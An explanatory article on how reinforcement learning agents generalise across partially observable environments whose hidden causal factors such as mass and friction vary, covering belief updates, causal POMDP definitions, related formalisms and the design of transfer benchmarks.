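# Generalisation of reinforcement learning agents across partially observable environments with varying causal factors

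## Partly hidden environments and the agents trained in them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a video game, a simulated robot on a floor or a real robot arm at a table. Researchers often train and test an agent in the same environment. Generalisation across environments is harder, because the test environment shares the structure of the training environments but differs in some details. For example, the load may be heavier, the floor slicker, the sensor noisier or the reward rule different. Often the agent's sensors do not reveal which of these has changed, so the agent has to infer it from how the environment responds.

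### States, rewards and policies

Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, meaning a full description of everything that bears on what happens next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is just a number. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

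$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward is worth than an immediate one. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild reason to reach rewards sooner. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. The discounted sum of rewards can also be read as the expected undiscounted sum in a world that has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending after each step.

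A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It takes whatever information the agent has and returns an action, or a probability for each action. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

If the agent can see the state, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$, where $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and the reward function $R(s, a)$ gives the expected reward for taking $a$ in $s$. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so a policy can choose actions from the current state alone.

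In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation instead of the state itself. The tuple becomes $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$, where $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations and the emission function, also called the observation function, $O(o \mid s', a)$, gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. An MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state. For a robot in an office building, a dozen corridor junctions may look alike, and camera errors may also make a T-junction look like a corner.

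### Belief, and the tiger problem

What the agent does have is its history: the observations, actions and rewards of the episode so far. A history grows with every step, which makes it an awkward thing to base decisions on. The classical remedy is to boil it down to a belief, a probability distribution over the states the environment might be in. If the agent held belief $b$, took action $a$ and then observed $o$, Bayes' rule gives its new belief in each state $s'$:

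$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the predicted belief, found by passing the old belief through the transition function. The factor in front corrects this prediction by giving more weight to states that make the observation likely. The denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. If $T$ and $O$ are correct, the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that nothing else in the past would improve the agent's predictions or its expected return. A POMDP can therefore be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs.

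Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate this with a small problem that has become a standard example. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent may also listen for the tiger, with a penalty of 1, but it hears the tiger behind the correct door only 85% of the time. Opening either door ends the round, and the tiger is then placed behind a random door.

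Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and only the correction matters. Suppose the first hint is "left". The belief that the tiger is on the left becomes

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85,$$

and a second "left" raises it to

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} \approx 0.97.$$

If the second hint is "right" instead, the two cancel and the belief returns to 0.5. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door follows directly:

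| Hints so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| one "left" | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| two "left" | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| one "left", one "right" | 0.50 | −45 |

After one hint, the agent clearly favours one door, but opening it would still have a negative expected reward. A best guess at the state is therefore a poor substitute for a belief, because it leaves out how sure the agent is. With a single decision left, opening a door beats listening only once the belief reaches 0.90. With no fixed end to the game, the optimal policy is to listen until one side is two hints ahead and then open the other door. Kaelbling and colleagues also computed the optimal policy for hints that are right only 65% of the time, which waits for a lead of five. A lead of four would already put the belief at 0.92, but listening again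 still has a higher expected reward than opening a door.

In the formalism, listening is an action like any other. Listening changes what the agent will observe, while opening a door changes the state and yields a reward, and the same calculation of expected return applies to both. Many actions both provide information and change the state, as when a robot learns that a corridor is a dead end by driving into the wall.

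The prediction step matters once the agent moves. Take four cells in a row from west to east, where the third is a recognisable goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts in one of those three with equal probability. It tries to move east, which succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise carries it west, and a wall stops it at either end. If it does not reach the goal, its belief over the four cells becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second try with the same result, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly confident that it is in the easternmost cell, even though its observation was the same after both moves.

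Memory makes this possible. In the tiger problem, an agent that used only the latest hint could either listen once and open a door, for an average reward of −7.5 a round, or listen forever at −1 a step. Waiting until one side leads by two hints takes about 2.7 hints on average and yields an average reward of about +4 a round. The agent only has to remember a running count of the lead, but without that memory no policy in this problem achieves a positive average reward.

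### How neural agents learn and remember

The belief update requires the transition and emission functions, which a learning agent generally does not know at the start. Even when both are known, exact planning over beliefs is intractable for all but small problems. Most current agents do not compute an explicit belief and instead train a neural network to act well, using one of two broad approaches.

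One way to train an agent is to have it learn the values of actions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates $Q(s, a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Training draws random samples of stored past experience and moves each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the discounted estimated value of the best next action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, except for a share of actions chosen at random so that it keeps exploring.

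Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a network outputs a probability for each action. After the agent has acted for a while, the update makes an action more likely if it turned out better than a learned estimate of the expected return, and less likely if worse. PPO also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, before the agent gathers fresh data. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this limit raised the average score from −0.39 to 0.82.

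Neither algorithm supplies memory, which depends on the network's inputs and architecture. The simple option is to give the network a window of recent observations. A single frame of an Atari game such as Pong shows where the ball is but not how fast it is moving. Mnih and colleagues note that the current screen alone cannot reveal the whole situation, and they gave DQN the last four frames. For most of those games, four frames make the POMDP very close to an MDP. However, the agent loses any information older than the window. A window can fail even in the tiger problem. After a long run of alternating hints, it no longer shows which side came first, so the agent can't tell whether either side has had more hints.

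A recurrent network updates an internal state with each observation, so in principle it can retain information from the start of the episode. The most common type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) found no game among those they examined that stayed partly hidden when the agent saw four frames, so they made the screen flicker. Their recurrent agent saw one frame at a time, yet individual units in it learned to respond to events that no single frame shows, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. The internal state serves as a belief, but Murphy points out that it contains no explicit measure of uncertainty, so recurrent agents typically do not plan actions to gain information. Such behaviour can emerge when training covers many related tasks.

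Memory is useful even when the agent can see every position and velocity. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) adds a variable to the POMDP that describes the environment, stays fixed within an episode and is unknown to the agent. Past transitions carry information about this variable. For example, an agent cannot tell a block's weight from its position, but it can infer something about the weight from how far the block moved after the last push. Formally, the unknown weight is a part of the state that never changes, and the agent can hold a belief about it as it can about any other part of the state.

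### Observing a value and setting it

Weight and friction are examples of causal factors, which are quantities that the agent cannot change, that stay fixed within an episode and that affect what happens. For such a factor $h$, conditioning on $h = v$ means looking only at the cases where $h$ happens to equal $v$. Intervening, written $do(h = v)$, means setting $h$ to $v$, whatever would otherwise have determined it, while leaving every other mechanism unchanged.

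Conditional and interventional probabilities can differ greatly. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) uses the example of visits to the doctor. People who visit a doctor are more likely than average to be ill, so $P(\text{ill} \mid \text{visit})$ is high. Sending a random person to the doctor does not make them ill, so $P(\text{ill} \mid do(\text{visit}))$ is the ordinary rate of illness.

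Suppose a warehouse holds equal numbers of wooden blocks, which are light and smooth, and concrete blocks, which are heavy and rough. Choosing a heavy block then also means choosing a rough one, and both properties make it hard to slide. Hiding a lead weight inside a randomly chosen block is the intervention $do(\text{mass} = \text{heavy})$. It leaves the surface unchanged, so half of the blocks treated this way are heavy and smooth, a combination the warehouse never contained. The block's material is a confounder, a common cause of two quantities, here mass and roughness, that makes one look like a sign of the other.

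Observing that a factor has some value and setting it to that value lead to the same predictions when the factor has no causes in the model, or when the analyst already holds those causes fixed. Simulators often meet this condition because the designer draws each factor independently at random. The person running the simulator can therefore carry out $do(h = v)$, but the agent can intervene only through its own actions. Schulte and Poupart argue that when an agent learns from its own experience, no unseen common cause can link its actions to the reward, because the agent has access to whatever prompted each action.

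### An unfamiliar block

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target. At the start of each episode, they drew new values for the puck's mass and friction and for dozens of other properties of the arm and table. The policy never received those values. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm with no further training. An LSTM policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, a network with a window of eight past steps in 70% of 20, and a network with no memory in 67% of 12. A memoryless network trained on a single fixed setting failed all 10 of its trials.

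Those numbers strongly support varied training, but the case for memory is weaker. There are too few trials to distinguish 70% from 67%, and the LSTM's lead, though larger, is based on a few dozen pushes. The memoryless policy also did strikingly well, apparently because one cautious way of pushing suits many pucks, even though the agent never identifies which puck it has.

The real puck weighed about 0.2 kg, well inside the training range of 0.1 to 0.4 kg, but the next object may fall outside that range. Suppose a robot has learned to push blocks of various masses and frictions, none of which it could see, and is then given a new block that doesn't move when pushed. *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou et al., 2021) observes that the failed push could mean either that the block is heavy or that its underside is rough. Can the robot still get the block to its target, and what about its training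 determines whether it can?

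## What a causal factor of an environment is

Mass and friction are easy to pick out because they already have names in physics. A general definition must also cover quantities that nobody has named, so it can refer only to what an agent can do and observe. Sontakke and colleagues proposed such a definition in the paper with the puzzle of the block that doesn't move. They start from a POMDP and a distance function $d$ that measures how different two sequences of observations are. A set of variables is a set of $\epsilon$-causal factors if every variable $h$ in it meets two conditions, called separation and intervention here.

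Separation means that a unique sequence of actions $a_{0:T}$ sorts the environments into groups. The agent carries out the same actions in each environment, and the resulting observation sequences $o_{0:T}$ fall into disjoint clusters. Any two sequences from different clusters $C_a$ and $C_b$ are more than $\epsilon$ apart:

$$\min\{\, d(o_{0:T}, o'_{0:T}) : o_{0:T} \in C_a,\; o'_{0:T} \in C_b \,\} > \epsilon$$

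Intervention means that $h$ itself produces the difference. Under those actions, setting $h$ to one value rather than another changes the probabilities of what the agent observes. For all $v \neq v'$,

$$p(o_{0:T} \mid do(h = v), a_{0:T}) \neq p(o_{0:T} \mid do(h = v'), a_{0:T})$$

For example, an agent can test mass by grasping each block and pulling it upwards with a fixed force. Light blocks rise and heavy ones stay put, so the outcomes form two clusters. The agent learns only whether a block is "liftable" or "not liftable", not its mass in kilograms. The intervention condition excludes properties that merely correlate with a causal factor. If all the heavy blocks and only those happened to be red, colour would predict which blocks rise as well as mass does. But repainting a block does not change how it rises, so colour is not a causal factor for an agent that observes only positions.

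### The causal POMDP and its selector function

Sontakke and colleagues split the hidden state in two to describe how factors act. The controllable state $s^c$ holds what the agent can alter, such as the positions of the block and the robot's fingers. The uncontrollable part is the set $H$ of causal factors, which stay constant while the agent is in one environment. The agent sees neither part directly.

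Only some factors matter at any given moment. A selector function $f_{sel}$ takes the factors, the controllable state and the action, and returns the subset of factors that affects the next step. The transition function becomes

$$T\big(s^c_{t+1} \mid s^c_t,\; f_{sel}(H, s^c_t, a_t),\; a_t\big)$$

A factor belongs to the subset if intervening on it would change the distribution of the next controllable state. In the paper's example, a robot throws a block upwards and the subset contains only gravity. If the action is a force, the subset also contains the block's mass. The selector function is a property of the environment that nobody programs and the agent never computes, though the agent influences its output through its actions. Causal curiosity, the training method in the same paper, rewards action sequences for which a single factor explains the outcome.

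The formalism leaves out factors that affect only observations, such as sensor noise. The emission function receives the same subset of factors as the transition function, and a factor is selected for that subset only if it affects transitions. The reward function does not depend on the factors. AdaRL, a later method, avoids both problems by giving transitions, observations and rewards separate factors.

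### Five awkward cases

While a block is in the air, its friction with the floor has no effect, and an agent that only ever tossed blocks could not tell a high-friction block from a low-friction one. Friction is still a causal factor, because the definition requires only one action sequence that exposes it. The selector function separately indicates whether friction matters at a given moment.

When a block won't move, it is harder to tell whether mass or friction is the cause. Suppose block A has a mass of 4 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.25, while block B has a mass of 1 kg and a coefficient of 1. In the simplest model of friction, a block starts to slide once the push exceeds $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $m$ is the mass and $g$ is gravity. With $g$ rounded to 10 m/s², that threshold is 10 newtons for both blocks, so a push of 8 newtons moves neither. An upward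 pull of 20 newtons lifts B, which weighs 10 newtons, but not A, which weighs 40. Floor friction doesn't affect the pull, so the result depends on mass alone.

An agent can identify a block's mass and friction from a history of pushes, even though both affect every push. Above the threshold, a push of force $F$ gives the block an acceleration of $F/m - \mu g$. At 12 newtons, A accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and B at 2 m/s². One such push gives one equation with two unknowns, but a second at a different strength determines both. Sontakke and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that an agent trained only for reward would just push harder and still not know which factor had held the block back. Lifting makes the inference easier, since the agent needs only one outcome.

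Some factors do not affect the observations. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a toy problem with a hidden bit and two actions, 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the action differs from the bit and 0 if it matches. If the agent observes only the state, no action sequence can distinguish the bit's two values, so the bit is not an $\epsilon$-causal factor, even though it determines which action is right. A policy that ignores the bit averages a reward of 0.5 per step when both values are equally likely, but an agent that remembers its first reward can choose the right action on every later step. It therefore makes sense to include rewards in the agent's observations.

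An agent can also fail to notice a factor because it never varied in training. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota et al., 2021) describes a robot that learns to lift cubes of many masses with a healthy motor. If the motor breaks, a light cube seems heavy, and training has prepared the robot to explain the difficulty only by the cube's mass. The paper's aviation example suggests that deliberately testing how the system responds can help. An autopilot trained in various crosswinds might attribute the effects of an engine failure to wind, whereas an experienced pilot would yaw the aircraft from side to side and notice how poorly it responds.

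Finally, a factor may change during an episode. Biedenkapp criticises the assumption of fixed values and separates changes imposed by the environment from those driven by the agent's own behaviour. For example, friction changes suddenly when a robot steps off a paved path onto grass, while its battery drains gradually as it works. Often, choosing different variables allows the factors to be treated as fixed. Pavement and grass each have constant friction, and the robot's position determines which value applies. Battery charge belongs in the controllable state, and battery capacity can be the fixed factor. Where this is not possible, the hidden value needs its own dynamics. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) adds a transition function for the hidden parameter, so the agent has to predict how the parameter changes as well as correct its belief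 about it.

### What uniqueness and distance exclude

The word "unique" makes more sense if it means that the action sequence is specific to the factor, so that the selector function returns that factor and no other throughout. This reading still excludes factors that only ever act in combination with others. A literal reading would exclude almost every factor, because more than one sequence usually works. If a pull of 20 newtons separates light blocks from heavy ones, a pull of 20.1 newtons usually does too. In Sontakke and colleagues' experiments, some training runs produced a clean grasp and lift, while others produced a lift that used the wall for support.

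Requiring a fixed sequence of actions is also a limitation, because one sequence will often miss the block if the block starts in a different place each time. An agent that first looks for the block and then lifts it can succeed, but its policy reacts to observations, which the definition does not allow.

A value of $\epsilon$ is hard to interpret without knowing the distance function, which coordinates the agent observes, and their units. Sontakke and colleagues used soft dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences in time to align them before comparing them, so it gives little weight to differences in timing. A delay in the motors mainly shifts the same movement later, so the resulting distance could fall below $\epsilon$ even if the delay ruins the agent's performance.

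Separating outcomes into clusters also requires gaps between them. If mass can take any value in a range and the outcome varies smoothly with it, the outcomes form a continuous band that no positive $\epsilon$ can split. The experiments had gaps because they used a limited set of block masses, such as five between 0.1 and 0.5 kg. The intervention condition is hard to meet for a different reason, which is that it applies to every pair of values. Two blocks that are both too heavy to lift behave identically under the pull, so mass fails the condition unless "heavy" counts as a single value. Sensor noise meets the intervention condition but fails separation, because readings from a good sensor are among those a bad one could produce.

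A looser version of the intervention condition avoids these problems. A fixed quantity that the agent can't change is a causal factor if, for some way of acting and some pair of values, setting it to one value rather than the other changes the distribution of observations or rewards. This definition covers sensor noise, motor delay and the hidden reward bit, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can isolate the factor with a single experiment.

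### Contexts, hidden parameters and latent models

Several older formalisms also describe families of environments in which something stays fixed within each environment. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines a contextual MDP as a set of contexts, shared states and actions, and a function that assigns an MDP to each context. Its motivating example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location and device. The agent may or may not observe the context, but most of the paper's analysis assumes that it does not. The definition places no probability distribution on contexts, so an adversary could choose each one.

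The hidden-parameter MDP does have such a distribution. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, imagine an agent that swings bats of various weights and lengths. Nature draws a parameter vector $\theta$ from a prior whenever the agent picks up a new bat, and $\theta$ stays fixed until the next one. Only the dynamics depend on $\theta$ in the original version, and the agent knows when the bat has changed. Their learning method models the change in state dimension $d$ under action $a$ as

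$$s'_d - s_d \sim \sum_k z_{kad}\, w_k\, f_{kad}(s) + \text{noise}$$

Here $w_k$ is the value of the $k$-th hidden parameter in the current environment, and $f_{kad}$ describes its effect in each state. The switch $z_{kad}$ is 1 if the parameter matters for dimension $d$ and action $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. The switches serve much of the same purpose as the selector function, which came eight years later, except that the method learns the switches from data. They don't depend on the state, so $f_{kad}$ would have to be zero in mid-air to capture that friction has no effect there.

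In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the whole transition function can be unknown. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes planning over hyper-states, each of which combines the physical state with the agent's current belief about the model. The classic version represents this belief with transition counts. For example, if the agent starts with an imaginary count of one each for "moves" and "stays", and then sees a block move on two pushes out of three, it estimates the chance of movement as $(1+2)/(2+3) = 0.6$. With 100 states and 4 actions, a full transition table has 39,600 free probabilities, whereas a hidden-parameter model might need only two numbers. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes an extension to POMDPs that adds counts for an unknown emission function.

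A latent MDP reduces the unknown to a label. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, let nature pick one of $M$ MDPs at the start of each episode, with probabilities $w_1, \dots, w_M$, and keep the choice hidden. If the agent knows the candidates, it updates its belief in candidate $m$ by

$$b_{t+1}(m) \propto b_t(m)\, T_m(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, R_m(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $R_m$ is the probability of the reward. Say a push moves a heavy block 20% of the time and a light one 80% of the time, with both kinds equally common. After one failed push the belief in "heavy" is 0.80, and after two it is 0.94. As with listening in the tiger problem, there is no prediction step, because the hidden label never changes.

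| Formalism | What varies | Does the agent see it? | Does it have a prior? | Does the agent see the rest of the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal POMDP | Factors that affect transitions and observations | No | Random, with no stated distribution | No |
| Contextual MDP | Transitions, rewards and starting state | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Hidden-parameter MDP | Transitions, through a few numbers; in later versions rewards too | No | Yes | Yes |
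| Bayes-adaptive MDP | Up to the whole transition function, and often rewards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Latent MDP | Which of $M$ MDPs is in force | No | Yes, the mixing weights | Yes |

These formalisms overlap. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) treats the hidden-parameter MDP as a contextual MDP whose context is hidden and fixed within an episode. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) restricts the Bayes-adaptive MDP to a finite set of known MDPs, which makes it a latent MDP. Kwon and colleagues list five other names for the latent MDP, including "contextual MDP". A more substantial difference, shown in the last column of the table, is that only in the causal POMDP does the agent have to infer both where things are and what they are like.

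### Folding the factor into the state

All of these families reduce to a single decision problem once there is a distribution over the factor. Let the new state be the pair $(s, h)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state and $h$ holds the factor values. The transition function of the larger problem is

$$\tilde{T}\big((s', h') \mid (s, h), a\big) = \begin{cases} T_h(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } h' = h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

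The emission and reward functions depend on $h$ through the state in the same way. An episode starts in $(s, h)$ with probability $p(h)\,p(s \mid h)$. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) likewise defines a contextual MDP as a POMDP whose context never changes within an episode. Training and test domains then share the same transition, emission and reward functions, and differ only in $p(h)$ and therefore in the distribution of starting states.

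Transfer to a new value of $h$ is harder than an ordinary change of starting state because no action changes $h$. The larger problem therefore consists of disconnected copies of the smaller one, one for each value of $h$. If training never included a 0.7 kg block, the agent has never visited any state in that copy, however thoroughly it explored the others. A Bayesian agent whose prior gives 0.7 kg zero probability cannot learn that the block has this mass, because each update multiplies the old probability and so leaves it at zero. To act well in a copy it has never visited, an agent has to assume something about how the copies resemble each other.

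Hallak and colleagues objected to folding for this reason. With 20 positions and 5 masses, the folded transition table has 10,000 entries per action, 8,000 of them zero by construction. Five separate tables need only 2,000 in total. They also thought the larger table makes it harder to generalise.

Folding has a clear benefit for planning because it keeps the value function piecewise linear and convex, a shape that standard POMDP planners rely on. In the tiger problem, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $110b - 100$, where $b$ is the belief that the tiger is on the left. Listening has a reward of $-1$ at every belief. Both rewards are linear in $b$, and the best one-step value is the higher of the two lines at each belief. Planning over more steps adds more lines, but their upper edge is still piecewise linear and convex. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under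 Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, proved that this also holds, over any finite number of steps, when the agent does not know which domain it is in. The agent keeps a joint belief over state and domain, and the value of any fixed plan is an average weighted by that belief, so it is still linear.

### Whether "causal" adds anything to "parameter"

Ceriscioli and Mohan use the term "causal POMDP" differently from Sontakke and colleagues. They divide the state into variables, each with its own mechanism, the rule that gives the variable's distribution from its causes. A new domain is an intervention on some of these mechanisms. The same change of floor can therefore be described as setting a friction factor or as altering the mechanism for the block's velocity. The other mechanisms stay the same in either description, and the case for calling the model causal depends on this.

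*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) states the idea as the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism does not change the others and that knowing one gives no information about the others. The paper also proposes the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms.

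The block example shows why this is useful. Suppose that half the blocks in a warehouse are heavy and that, as before, a push moves a heavy block 20% of the time and a light one 80% of the time. If the stock changes to 90% heavy, an agent that models the causal direction, from mass to movement, needs to update only the share of heavy blocks. An agent that had instead learned how often blocks move, and how likely a block that moved is to be heavy, would need to update both figures, because the first falls from 0.50 to 0.26 and the second rises from 0.20 to 0.69. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) describes needing fewer updates as a main argument for the efficiency of causal modelling. However, sparse shift is only a hypothesis about which changes are common. Moving a robot from a simulator to a real table, for example, may alter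 friction, delay, lighting and sensor noise together.

The causal view is also a reason to change one factor at a time. Sontakke and colleagues' agent cannot set real masses, so it groups the environments that it believes share a mass and studies other factors within each group. This is closer to conditioning than to intervention, though they call it an intervention on beliefs. In the warehouse of light, smooth wood and heavy, rough concrete, every block in the heavy group would be rough, so the agent could learn nothing about friction by comparing them. The method works when the factors vary independently across the training environments, which a simulator can arrange.

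One argument against calling these factors "causal" is that the *do* notation does not change any calculated value in such simulators or, as *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, in any POMDP without confounding. The intervention condition then means only that the parameter affects the data. Kirk and colleagues' formalism also assumes no shared structure between contexts, and a context may be just the random seed that generates a game level. Changing the seed can rearrange the whole level at once, with no separate mechanisms that stay unchanged. Many methods do not use such mechanisms even when they exist. For example, the LSTM policy that pushed pucks with a real robot arm received no list of factors, and its training did not require it to represent mass separately from friction.

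For some tasks, an agent gains nothing by separating mass from friction. Blocks A and B both need a push of 10 newtons to keep sliding at a steady speed, so an agent can push them correctly if it knows only the product of mass and friction. But if both blocks are moved onto ice, where each has a friction coefficient of 0.1, A needs 4 newtons and B needs 1. An agent that stored mass and friction separately can calculate both forces once it knows about the ice, while one that stored only the product has to push each block again.

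## How a family of environments becomes a test of transfer

Moving the two blocks onto ice is already a small test of transfer, since the agent has practised on one floor and must now work on another. To make such a test repeatable, a researcher has to:

1. choose the factors, their ranges and the function that each one enters;
2. decide which values the agent trains on and which it meets only in the test;
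3. fix what the agent may observe and how much data it may gather in a test domain;
4. choose other agents for comparison;
5. choose a score.

### Choosing the factors

An agent that copes with a change in one function may fail when another function changes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) collects results from Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark. In one experiment, PPO learned to make a simulated two-legged robot run without noise, and earned a return of 5,751 under those conditions. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the robot's actions, which changes the transition function, reduced the return to 3,790. Adding noise with the same standard deviation to its observations reduced the return to 901. This does not show that observation noise is worse in general, because equal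 standard deviations need not be equally severe disturbances. But a test with only action noise would have made the policy seem much more robust than a test with only observation noise.

Changing which factor varies can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Wibowo and colleagues compare PIE-G and SGQN, which learn simulated robot-hand tasks from images. When colours changed a lot, PIE-G succeeded in 60% of attempts and SGQN in 32%, but when the camera position changed a lot, PIE-G succeeded in 16% and SGQN in 51%.

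Changing two functions at once can hide both changes. Suppose that during training an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. In the test domain, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera mirrors the picture. The agent sees "left" at the start of 70% of episodes in both domains, and can detect the difference only by moving and watching the picture shift the wrong way.

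The choice of parameter ranges is partly a matter of judgement. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose ranges by hand for six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They wanted a policy trained at the default values to struggle in a moderate range and fail in an extreme one, so a low score in the extreme range partly reflects where they set its limits.

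### Splitting the values

Suppose a researcher uses five masses and five friction coefficients, which gives 25 domains. Each cell below shows the domain's role and the push needed to make the block slide, with gravity again rounded to 10 m/s².

| Mass | Friction 0.1 | Friction 0.2 | Friction 0.3 | Friction 0.4 | Friction 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | train, 1 N | train, 2 N | interpolation, 3 N | train, 4 N | extrapolation, 5 N |
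| 2 kg | train, 2 N | train, 4 N | interpolation, 6 N | train, 8 N | extrapolation, 10 N |
| 3 kg | interpolation, 3 N | interpolation, 6 N | interpolation, 9 N | interpolation, 12 N | extrapolation, 15 N |
| 4 kg | train, 4 N | train, 8 N | interpolation, 12 N | new combination, 16 N | extrapolation, 20 N |
| 5 kg | extrapolation, 5 N | extrapolation, 10 N | extrapolation, 15 N | extrapolation, 20 N | extrapolation, 25 N |

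The agent trains in eight domains. Interpolation tests use a mass of 3 kg or a friction of 0.3, new values that lie between those seen in training. Extrapolation tests use a mass of 5 kg or a friction of 0.5, which are outside the training range. The remaining combination is 4 kg with 0.4. The agent has trained on both values but never together, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation.

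They expect interpolation to be easiest when a factor's values have a natural order, as masses do. Extrapolation is harder, and hardest for a factor with no order, such as a block's material, because a new material does not lie further along any scale. They also recommend scoring each kind of test separately, since a single average hides where an agent fails.

Even these labels can mislead, because they describe the factor values rather than the force the task requires. In training, the agent needs pushes of 1 to 8 newtons. The new combination needs 16, and three of the interpolation cells need more than 8, but two of the extrapolation cells need only 5. For an agent that had learned only the product of mass and friction, those two extrapolation cells would fall within the training range and the new combination would fall outside it.

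Transfer also depends on which combinations of values the agent trains on. Suppose it trained on every mass at a friction of 0.1, and on every friction at a mass of 1 kg. It would have trained on all ten values but never on a heavy block on a rough floor, and it would have no experience of how the two factors combine.

### How much data the agent gets from the test domain

Kirk and colleagues define zero-shot transfer as transfer in which the agent neither trains nor gathers data in the test domains before the scored episode. Its policy may still depend on the history of that episode. For example, an agent that pushes a block gently, sees that it stays put and then pushes harder has adapted within the episode, and this counts as zero-shot transfer. A recurrent network can adapt this way with fixed weights, because only its internal state changes.

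Few-shot adaptation would give the agent, say, ten practice pushes before scoring starts. The resulting scores are not comparable with those of an agent that adapts within the scored episode, because that agent loses time with each exploratory push.

A reader can't tell from a method's name which rule applies. One method that Packer and colleagues tested, RL², trains a recurrent network that keeps its internal state from one episode to the next. They gave it two episodes in each test domain and scored only the second, so the test measured few-shot adaptation even though the network's weights didn't change.

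If the reward rule varies, the agent also needs a way to find out which rule applies, as with the hidden reward bit. Many benchmarks therefore give the agent a description of its goal.

### What each comparison agent rules out

A return of 65 in the test domains means little without other agents to compare it with. Three are common.

The first agent trains on all the training domains pooled together, without access to the factor values. Robotics researchers call this domain randomisation, and Peng and colleagues used it to train the arm that pushed pucks. If a new method beats this agent with the same network size and training budget, varied training alone cannot explain the improvement.

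Another agent trains only in the test domain. If it also scores badly, the domain may be hard to learn, so the new method's failure there is weak evidence of poor transfer.

The last comparison agent receives the factor values as extra inputs. If it succeeds where the pooled agent fails, the pooled agent probably lacked information about the factors. If both fail, supplying the values was not enough.

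Suppose the pooled agent scores 50, the new method 65, the agent given the factor values 80, and the agent trained in the test domain 85. Knowing the values adds 30 points, and the new method achieves half of that gain by inference.

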